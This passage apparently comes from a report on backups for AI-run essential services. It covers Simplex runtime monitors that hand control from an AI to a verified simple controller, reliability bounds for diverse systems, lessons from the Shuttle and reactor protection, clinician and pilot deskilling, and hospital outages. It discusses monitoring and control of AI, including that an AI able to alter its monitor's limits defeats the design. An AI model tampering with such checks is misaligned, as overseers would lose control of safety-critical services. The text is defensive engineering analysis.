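Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. For example, an AI might run the pumps that fill a water tank four metres deep. It saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap and letting the level fall at other times. The level must never drop below one metre, or the fire hydrants lose pressure. The simple controller's only rule is to run every pump at full speed.

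The engineers first work out the lowest level from which the simple controller can still rescue the tank. With the pumps off, the level falls by at most half a metre an hour. The pumps take 20 minutes to reach full flow, which is enough to hold the level, and the monitor checks the tank every 10 minutes. In the worst case, the level therefore falls for 30 minutes after a check that finds nothing wrong, a drop of 0.25 metres. The monitor lets the AI control the pumps freely while the level is above 1.25 metres. At or below that level, it switches them to the simple controller. It returns control to the AI only when the tank is well above the limit, at two metres for instance, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

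The monitor can check whether the AI's decisions are safe without judging whether they are good. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that nobody may be able to tell whether a control command is correct, but it is safe to carry out if the resulting state is still within the stability margin. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that margin and allows all others.

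The faster the backup, the more freedom the AI can have. Suppose the tank's fallback is an operator who needs two hours to drive there and start the pumps. The level could then fall for two and a half hours, so the monitor would have to call her at 2.25 metres. The AI could use only the top 1.75 metres of the tank instead of 2.75, and would save less money. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses the same limit in mobile robots. The system it describes has several safe controllers and works out, while the robot is running, which region each can recover from. It kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and took at most 4.13 milliseconds to make each decision.

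Sha gives the Boeing 777 airliner as an example of the principle in service. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller could handle. In any such design, Sha says, engineers must verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have allowed for. A tank design that let the AI change the monitor's 1.25-metre limit would fail the first check.

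Simplex began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they kept running. Sha and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that a system of three voting computers is awkward to upgrade. Improving one computer has no effect because the other two outvote it, and upgrading two lets a bug in the upgrade win the vote. They proposed backups that can give different answers from the primary as long as both meet the essential requirements, much as an oxygen mask keeps a passenger alive without matching a pressurised cabin.

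A small backup may also be a better use of money than a second full system. Lecture slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, use a model in which a program's failure rate rises with its complexity and falls with the effort spent on it. A program that would fail once in ten years on average if it received the whole budget has a 9.5% chance of failing within a year. Splitting the same budget among three such programs that vote raises the chance of failure to 16.7%, because each program is less reliable. If half the budget instead goes to a backup one-tenth as complex, the chance that both the main program and the backup fail within the year is about 0.4%. The last figure assumes that the failures are independent and that the monitor never errs, and the rule about effort is itself an assumption.

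Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the design with neural networks as the capable controllers, on a rover and on an upright pendulum that falls unless its motor keeps correcting it. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the simple controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so its monitor enforced limits such as speed and distance from obstacles. In both systems, the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural networks. The two controllers ran on one chip, separated by software, so this version protects against a faulty neural network but not against a chip failure. Separate computers would protect against both, but they add size, weight and power consumption.

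For many essential services, the hard part is the monitor. A tank's monitor only has to compare the measured level with a limit. A nurse roster has no such level, but software can check that each shift has enough qualified nurses and that nobody works more than the legal hours. If the AI's roster fails the check, the hospital uses a crude one with fixed teams. In a similar example from Sha, a simple program checks whether a fast, unverified program has sorted a list correctly, and a slow, verified one takes over if it hasn't. But no simple check can show whether an AI has judged the urgency of an emergency call correctly, because that takes the same judgement as the original task. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that change cloud systems. Classic monitors guard limits that engineers can state formally, while any check on the meaning of a decision remains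 probabilistic.

Researchers are trying to extend the idea to such cases. *ADMITBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a language model's advice to an industrial plant passes a series of independent checks, but it does not protect a running plant. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) proposes a dedicated layer to check AI decisions in telecoms networks and describes that layer as missing today.

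### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Sha's argument from cost assumed that the two controllers fail independently, but the Knight–Leveson experiment gives good reason to doubt this. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid this assumption when the backup is simple enough to have a real chance of containing no critical faults.

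Call the capable system A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make things safe on its own. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, Littlewood and Rushby use a different kind of number. They let p_B be the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand, somewhere, on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. So the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

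P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Here it is valid to multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B contains a fault. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs was not valid, because a demand that makes A fail is probably a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But whether B contains a fault was settled when its builders finished it and doesn't depend on today's demand, so A's failure gives no information about it. The result therefore has no covariance term to estimate.

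Suppose an AI controls the chlorine at a water treatment works. Occasionally a dosing valve sticks, and the outlet must be closed before the water reaches customers. The AI fails to close it on 1 such occasion in 1,000. A hardwired cut-out also closes the outlet when the chlorine is too high, and engineers put the probability that its design has any fault at 1 in 100. The probability that both fail when a valve sticks is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100 is the probability that a fault exists, not the rate at which the cut-out fails. If the cut-out were known to fail 1 time in 100, it would certainly have a fault, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000, the same as for the AI alone.

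Littlewood and Rushby add a term for anything that could defeat both systems together, such as a misunderstanding about what counts as safe:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which brings the total for the treatment works to about 2 in 100,000. Improving the AI tenfold would lower that total only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C would then make up most of it. If the AI and the cut-out both read the same chlorine probe, and that probe misleads them on 1 occasion in 2,000, the total rises to about 51 in 100,000, and the cut-out can be relied on to prevent only about half of the AI's failures.

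Two aviation incidents show how C can grow. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software mishandled false spikes in the data on the angle of the airflow. The flight controls had diverse software, but this step had no diverse backup. On 8 February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to move the fuel, but the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, yet the system had rated it the healthier of the two. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but it could not warn the crew because the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed.

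The estimate of p_B is also open to dispute. Analysis and formal proof can support it, but a proof only shows that the design matches its specification, which may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests rules out the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the channel must then be replaced entirely. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. They also leave out hardware breakdowns, so the engineers at the treatment works would have to add the chance of a corroded contact. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" simple channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

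False alarms also add up. If the AI closes the outlet needlessly once a year and the cut-out does so twice, the town loses its water three times a year. An unnecessary shutdown at a reactor may cost only money, but cutting off a town's water is itself dangerous.

Of the five kinds of backup, the argument suits hardwired equipment and very small rule-based programs. Nobody could seriously claim that an AI model or a tired dispatcher will never fail, so an operator using either as a backup still has to estimate how often it and the main system fail on the same cases.

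### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case of a backup that started out simple and grew. Four of its computers ran identical primary software, so one fault could have stopped all four. Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the original design had no backup for them. A review panel objected before the first landing tests because synchronizing the four computers was complex and the crew had no direct manual control. Apollo astronauts, by contrast, could bypass the electronics and fire the steering jets directly.

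NASA loaded a fifth computer on the Space Shuttle with separately written backup software. The first version had about 12,000 words of code, and its early purpose was only to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out. A team of fewer than 50 people tested it in hundreds of simulated flights. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, a backup with reduced capabilities was not suitable for orbital missions, so the software had to be able to continue into orbit or bring the crew home from any situation. It grew to almost 100,000 words, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary software, according to a companion paper by Humphrey and Price.

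By Littlewood and Rushby's argument, such growth weakens the case for relying on the backup. If, for illustration, each thousand words of code had a 0.2% chance of hiding a critical fault, the probability that the backup contains at least one would rise from 2.4% at 12,000 words to 18% at 100,000.

The backup was independent of coding mistakes in the primary, because different companies wrote the two, but it was independent of little else. It ran on the same type of computer and, once engaged, used the same sensors and controls. Johnson explains in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study* that it also monitored the primary computers to keep track of the vehicle's state. To save money, its developers reused the primary's test data wherever they could. In one test the two systems agreed very closely, but both were wrong. Chevers says the error would not have mattered much in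 flight, but the developers did more independent analysis afterwards. They also noticed that most of their tests started from normal conditions, whereas the backup would take over only after a massive failure, so they added about 100 stress cases.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first orbital flight was due to launch, the crew and technicians could not start the backup properly. Jack Garman of NASA wrote that starting it was impossible with the primary already running. The cause was a timing error in the primary, which the backup had detected. The link that let the backup follow the primary also let this fault keep the backup from starting. Chevers says the mission could have flown safely anyway, but it took several days to establish that.

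According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no Shuttle crew had needed the backup by then, so its record gives no direct evidence of whether it would have saved a Shuttle.

### Reactor protection and the Ukrainian grid

A nuclear reactor is an easier case, because it has a safe state that a simple device can reach. Britain's Sizewell B power station, which prompted Littlewood's work, has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. Its builders had to show only that it would fail no more than 1 in 1,000 of the times it was needed. The secondary system is hardwired and does much less. Software faults can't affect it, but a mistake about when a reactor needs to shut down could still affect both systems.

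The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants since the 1990s to consider that one software fault could disable all the identical channels of a digital protection system. If such a fault would defeat a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function, one the same fault is unlikely to disable. This backup can be a simpler automatic system, or an operator's action if there is enough time. In 2023 the commissioners allowed plants to use risk analysis to justify other approaches, including having no diverse automatic backup where the risk is low enough. This saves money on functions that hardly matter, but it makes the decision depend more on estimates of common-cause failure, which are the weakest numbers in the analysis.

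Manual operation was the backup that worked when attackers cut off power in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, they took over the control systems of three electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the control rooms used to reach the substations. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This did not depend on the control software, the network or the stolen passwords, but it did require vehicles, passable roads, undamaged breakers and people who knew what to do. Restoring normal operation was much harder, and the companies ran with limited control for weeks afterwards.

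American senators concluded that manual equipment had limited the damage in Ukraine, and that a more automated grid might have fared worse. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories. The laboratories were to look for weaknesses in the most important energy control systems and study ways to isolate them, including analogue devices and physical controls. A related national engineering strategy, published by the Department of Energy in 2022, encourages engineers to design systems that prevent the worst consequences of an attack, but it did not test analogue backups. The evidence from Ukraine is still stronger, but it covers only a few hours on one grid with enough crews within reach of the substations.

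### Work that only AI can carry

For some functions, no backup can handle the full load without AI. The difficulty comes when a task needs both speed and something that only AI does well, such as interpreting a camera image. A driverless bus that loses its vision system cannot get through traffic by following a fixed rule, so it can only stop, preferably in a safe place rather than in a tunnel. Speed alone is seldom the obstacle, because a simple automatic controller can make corrections too fast for any person, such as the many per second needed to keep a pendulum from falling.

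Volume is a more common obstacle. Imagine a bank whose AI checks two million payments a day for fraud. At three minutes each, a person could check 140 in a seven-hour shift, so the bank would need more than 14,000 people. If a fixed rule picked out the riskiest 0.1%, such as large payments to new recipients, 15 people could check them. The other 1,998,000 payments would have only the rule to protect them. Criminals would soon learn to stay under its limits, so this backup might be acceptable for a weekend but not for three months.

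The knowledge needed to run a service without AI can also disappear. After an AI has run the water utility's pumps for five years, the settings that operators once used may no longer suit the pipes. The utility can guard against this cheaply by recording the AI's usual settings for every site, hour of the day and season, and printing them each month. For 40 sites, that comes to 3,840 settings. Operators could then run the pumps from the printed list without the AI or any computer. The list would include any mistakes the AI was making at the time, so an engineer should check a few settings at each printing.

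The choices that remain in such cases are a smaller service, a safe stop, or not handing the function to AI at all. A smaller service takes more planning than it seems to. Suppose that 50 of the ambulance service's 120 calls are life-threatening. Six dispatchers working by hand can handle 45 calls an hour, nearly enough for the urgent ones, but they don't know which calls are urgent until they answer them. If it takes one minute to find out and seven more to send an ambulance, answering all 120 calls uses up two of the dispatchers' six combined hours. The remaining four hours are enough for only 34 of the 50 urgent calls, so the service would need eight dispatchers to handle them all.

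A service can stop safely only if nobody is harmed while it is stopped, and many essential services don't meet that condition. A reactor can shut down and a payment can wait until Monday, but an intensive care ward can't stop, and neither could a Space Shuttle halfway to orbit. If a service can't stop safely and its backup can deliver only a reduced service that falls below the minimum, the operator has no real backup, even if it has contracts with several AI suppliers.

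The operator could then leave the function to people, or give the AI only part of it. The ambulance service might let the AI take calls only if eight dispatchers are always on shift, or use it only to advise dispatchers until the service has hired two more. But if the AI gets ambulances to patients sooner every day, a service that rejects it for lack of a backup may lose more lives than it would have lost in occasional outages. An operator can estimate the lives lost either way, and it should do so before cutting dispatchers, because adding two to a team of six is much easier than rebuilding a team that has gone.

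## Keeping people able to run the service without AI

Manual operation is probably the most common backup in plans, because it seems to cost nothing. The people who did the work before the AI was introduced are still on the payroll, so planners write that staff will go back to doing it by hand. It is also the easiest backup to lose. People would notice a missing generator, but a team can lose the ability to work by hand without anyone noticing until the AI stops.

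An operator can lose that ability by cutting staff, by letting the skills of the remaining staff fade, or by hiring people who never learn the task. The ambulance service's six dispatchers, working from paper at eight minutes a call, could handle 45 calls an hour. With some further invented figures, each kind of loss lowers that number in its own way:

| State of the team | Dispatchers who can work by hand | Minutes per call | Calls per hour |
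| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | 6 | 8 | 45 |
| The service cuts two posts | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Six remain, but they are out of practice | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| Two of the six have only ever worked with the AI | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Two posts cut, one of the other four untrained, the rest out of practice | 3 | 10 | 18 |

Practice alone would let the last team handle about 22 calls instead of 18, and teaching the untrained dispatcher alone would let it handle 24. Doing both would bring it to 30. The service needs more people to get back to 45.

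Mischari, Grof and Shapiro, in *AI and the Healthcare House of Cards*, think losing staff is worse than losing skill, because an organisation can't replace people quickly. They are investors in health technology and offer little evidence, but the point seems right. A dispatcher who is out of practice might need a few days to regain speed, while a new one needs months of training.

The share of staff who have never learned to do the task without AI grows slowly. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the service replaces them, after five years 41% of the team will never have worked without the AI. If the longest-serving staff always leave first, the figure is 50%, and after ten years nobody will be left who could teach the others.

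### Whether doctors get worse after using AI

The most discussed evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

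In those unaided examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The centres also became busier over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried. The number of advanced adenomas per examination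 did not change. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved earlier without it, which casts some doubt on the idea that they lost skill. Something else may have lowered both rates that winter, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks helpful partly because it makes unaided doctors worse. The data fit either explanation. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years, particularly for doctors who still worked without AI about half the time. The researchers suspect that doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off,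 and a lapse of attention should be easier to correct than a lost ability.

Critics quickly raised several of these points. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that it was unclear how the researchers had selected patients, and that the overall detection rate was low compared with the American target of 35%. Replying to letters in the journal, the researchers described the study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

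*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found no decline in how well doctors detected adenomas without AI. The study followed one centre for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept a high detection rate without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the AI and that the study had no beginners. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the same study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths.

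Work published in 2026 has not resolved the disagreement. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026) report on 139 US veterans' facilities, 42 of which were randomly assigned to receive the software. Detection at those 42 rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, but the researchers say that any effect on doctors' own skill remains undetermined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish one. In both the Polish and the Japanese study, about half of the examinations took place without AI, so neither can show what happens to doctors who use it every time, which is the case that matters most for a backup.

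### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automatic systems in turn. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

Without the autopilot, the 16 pilots could still control the aircraft. Their speed and height wandered more often than with the autopilot on, but they made few serious errors, even though only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off.

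The pilots did much worse without the computer that tracks the route. They still knew how to tune the older radio equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

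The researchers also made instruments fail, with the usual warnings disabled. Nearly all the pilots said something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When the altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off four times or more.

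The study had only 16 volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. The copilot was working for the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real copilot would have. Hand-flying skills may fade more than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft.

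If the pattern holds elsewhere, a water operator will remember how to open a valve but may struggle to decide which one to open next while three reservoirs are falling. A trainer who only watches people turn valves would then miss most of the problem. In the simulator, pilots whose minds had wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep these skills by closely following what the automation does, though they doubt people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

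### How often staff need to practise

In the clearest study of skill retention, from 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. As Casner and colleagues recount, the pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental arithmetic and keeping track of their position. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but they may fly by instruments only within six months of their last practice.

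Other skills may last longer. A 2011 anaesthesia study by Boet and others, cited by Casner and colleagues, reports in its title that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one realistic simulation session. Nobody seems to have measured skill retention among dispatchers, water operators or bank staff who have lost an AI system.

Staff could reasonably start by practising the thinking tasks every three months and the physical ones once or twice a year. The three-month interval is partly a guess, because pilots who were tested only after four months could have begun to forget much earlier. The operator can check whether an interval is short enough by testing staff at the start of each session, before any refresher. If they do worse than they did in the previous session, the interval is too long.

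Suppose the ambulance service employs 30 dispatchers to keep six on shift day and night, and each spends four hours every three months working from paper. That takes 480 hours a year, about 1% of their working time. The sessions should include deciding which ambulance to send when several calls are waiting, and should differ each time. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised instrument failures in training did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

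In their reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI can hide a decline without it. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors did about 34 each in the second period, so a hospital could use this method to assess a large department but not a single doctor.

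Staff can also practise during ordinary work by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. The service loses little, because it still uses the AI's answer before anyone acts. But people may be less careful when they know the AI's answer will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Scoring the first answers might counter that.

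### People who learn the job with the AI

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. It treats this as the easiest kind of skill loss to reverse, because resuming the missing practice should restore the skill, and the easiest to notice, because there are earlier results to compare with. Someone who learned the job with AI has no such results. The European Society for Organ Transplantation calls this case "never-skilling" in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*.

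Recent experiments bear mostly on this group. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers problems with fractions. About half could ask an AI model that already had the solutions. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Among the 585 people analyzed, those given the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the others solved 77%. The gap was wider in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% against 74%, but that version's rules for excluding people may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

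The AI group probably did worse because they missed the practice the others got from working through 11 problems, not because they forgot fractions in a quarter of an hour. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The volunteers chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect more capable people preferring hints.

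*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar result with logic puzzles. People used a simulated assistant more when asking had less of a downside, and those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. A trainer could apply this by making the AI slower or more awkward to consult during the first months of a job.

These were short experiments on volunteers with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about a nurse after two years on a ward. They do support having newcomers learn the task by hand and pass a test without AI before they get access to it. In the same set of replies to the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for regular AI-off sessions and structured assessments for trainee doctors, but admit that guidelines in this area have little evidence behind them. The operator should start this training while it still has people who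 can teach. In Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert*, the analyst Greg Schulz warns that experienced IT staff may leave before anyone has recorded what they know, including why they set up systems in a particular way.

### Eight weeks without computers at Hillel Yaffe

No hospital seems to have published figures for working without AI after a long period of relying on it. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks, which take away much more. On 13 October 2021, attackers locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel that serves about half a million people. Staff could not see who was on their wards or who had an appointment. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, compared the eight weeks after the attack with the same weeks of 2019:

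| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 | −16% |
| Emergency admissions to wards | 662 | 552 | −17% |
| Operations | 243 | 143 | −41% |
| Outpatient visits | 6,640 | 5,801 | −13% |
| Births | 86.3 | 78.6 | −9% |
| Heart catheterisations | 26.9 | 27.6 | +3% |
| Share of beds in use | 83% | 64% | −19 points |

The changes in outpatient visits, births and catheterisations were small enough to be due to chance. The number of operations fell the most, because the hospital stopped all non-urgent procedures until it had checked its ventilators, monitors and operating theatres.

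Staff wrote orders by hand, labelled blood samples with handwritten stickers and phoned through the results. They photographed scans with their smartphones so that radiologists could read them. Two midwives checked the identity of every newborn. The hospital had senior doctors decide who needed tests or a bed, which reduced the work for everyone else. It also gave the wards laptops that connected over mobile internet to a national patient record system, which the attack had not affected.

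The averages overstate how well paper worked, because the computers came back in stages. The laboratory system returned after a week, scans and admissions in the second week after the attack, and full patient records in the fourth. Emergency visits were lowest two weeks after the attack, at just over 1,500 compared with the usual 2,500 or so. Part of that fall was deliberate, since ambulances took patients with milder injuries elsewhere and people heard on the news that they should use other hospitals.

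These counts of activity don't show whether patients were harmed. Postponing an operation may harm a patient months later, and patients sent elsewhere may be harmed there. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments next to a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Waiting times and the number of patients who left without being seen also rose. Mischari and colleagues assert that such incidents are associated with a rise of more than 20% in hospital deaths, but they do not name the studies behind this figure.

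Hillel Yaffe's doctors had lost their records but could still diagnose. Doctors who had relied on AI for diagnosis might have weaker judgement and also lack information, although their hospital would probably still have its computers.

### Paper forms and written procedures

Hillel Yaffe's staff needed two or three days to produce a full set of replacement forms. A hospital with printed forms ready could have used them in the first hour. The University of Vermont Medical Center was also poorly prepared when attackers disabled 5,000 of its computers in October 2020. Its anatomic pathology laboratory's downtime policy was essentially one instruction, "Bring everything to a halt", according to Paxton (2021). Hospital staff had trained for outages of three to five days, but this one lasted thirty days, according to ABC17 News' *Hundreds of health care facilities were hit by ransomware last year*.

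Forms go out of date whenever a ward, a drug or a phone number changes. A simple rule is that whoever changes a screen also updates the matching form and prints it. Using the forms in every practice session will reveal missing boxes before they cause harm. Schulz advises against keeping recovery instructions, contact lists and configuration details only inside an AI service.

### Finding more people

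Practice can't replace people who have left. Before cutting any posts, an operator can limit the damage by deciding how many trained staff the minimum service needs. It can also keep a list of trained staff who have moved to other jobs in the organisation. There seems to be no published evaluation of how well such lists work when an AI is lost, so an operator has to make its own estimate.

Fewer people can step in than a list of backup staff shows. If an ambulance service lists twelve former dispatchers, perhaps half can come on a given night. If two-thirds of those have practised in the past three months, the service has four people ready to work. They also need working badges, valid certificates and a way to reach the control room when the phones are busy.

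Retired staff have an advantage over newcomers because they learned the work before the AI arrived. If they resemble the pilots, they will have kept the practised routines but lost some of their ability to follow a changing situation. They may also not know the current roads and hospitals. It would make sense for them to take calls and fill in forms while a current dispatcher decides where to send ambulances.

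Neighbouring services can help if they have spare capacity and don't depend on the same AI. Hillel Yaffe could send patients who needed complicated operations to other hospitals because the attack had not hit them. The emergency departments that Dameff and colleagues studied had working computers but still struggled with the extra patients. A mutual aid agreement should therefore state how many people or patients each side can take, and which shared failures would cancel it.

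### Whether practice harms today's patients

If AI improves a service, switching it off for practice gives some people a worse service now to protect against an outage that may never come. How much worse depends on how much the AI helps, and estimates for colonoscopy vary widely. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Her own hospital, Stanford, tried the software for three months and found no significant difference. In a trial that ReachMD describes, ten very experienced examiners found adenomas in 34.5% of examinations with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

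Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and does 50 of them without AI so that doctors stay in practice. If the 44 trials are right, about four of those 50 patients will have an adenoma that the doctor missed but would have found with AI. Now suppose the AI is unavailable for a month, when the clinic does about 83 colonoscopies. If practice prevents the whole six-point fall in detection that the Polish study reported, doctors will find adenomas in about five patients whose adenomas they would otherwise have missed. Practice would therefore mean up to four more patients with a missed adenoma every year, and about five fewer only in a year with a month-long outage. It may also help doctors notice when the AI gives bad answers, which this calculation doesn't include. But a colonoscopy can usually wait a month, so protection against an outage does not seem enough reason to withhold AI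 from these patients. An emergency call can't wait, so a similar calculation for the ambulance service could easily favour practice.

Simulation avoids most of the conflict. Dispatchers can work through last month's recorded calls on paper, at full speed, and compare their decisions with what happened. Doctors can look for adenomas in stored videos. Casner and colleagues say there is good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the thinking skills that pilots lose. But a simulator can teach only the situations someone has put into it, and staff know that no lives are at risk.

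Staff can practice on the live service when little is happening. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main information system from 2:00 to 3:30 one morning for an upgrade, after warning every department. Staff used emergency software instead and issued 22 prescriptions and test orders, which took an average of just under 19 minutes each to complete. But 282 people used the emergency prescription system that night, so most of them cannot have written a prescription. Quiet periods are safe partly because staff have so little to do, so they are poor practice for a busy afternoon.

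An ambulance service could have dispatchers practise on recorded calls to build speed, then handle a few real calls without AI on a quiet night, with a colleague ready to switch it back on. A trial of the whole service without AI needs more preparation.

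## Switching to the backup and back again

A team that has practised working on paper still needs somebody to tell it when to start. The handover from an AI to its backup has six steps. A person or a monitor detects that the AI is failing, and somebody decides to switch. The backup then needs the current *state* of the service, such as which calls are open and where each ambulance is. It takes over the work, runs for as long as the AI is out of service, and finally hands the work back.

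Delay in the early steps makes the later ones harder because work piles up. Suppose 60 emergency calls an hour are coming in and the handover takes 15 minutes, so 15 callers are waiting when the dispatchers start. With rule-based software, the six dispatchers can handle 90 calls an hour, 30 more than arrive, so they need half an hour to clear the queue. In the busiest hour, when 120 calls arrive, the queue would keep growing until demand fell.

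### The Optus outages of 2023 and 2025

On 8 November 2023, a nationwide outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers, according to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Emergency calls had a backup that shared very little with Optus. When someone dials Triple Zero, the emergency number, a phone that cannot attach to its own network should connect to any other network in range. Other companies' networks could have carried the calls, but ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) reported that thousands of people tried for hours and could not get through.

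The government commissioned a review by Richard Bean. The Australian Government's *Improving the governance and performance of Triple Zero* gives the principal cause as a lack of "wilting" on Optus's 3G network. A tower wilts when it shuts off its signal after losing its link to the core network, the central equipment that routes calls. Optus's 3G towers stayed on air, so some phones still found their home network and did not move to another. The backup was independent and working, but phones switched to it only when they could not find a signal from their home network.

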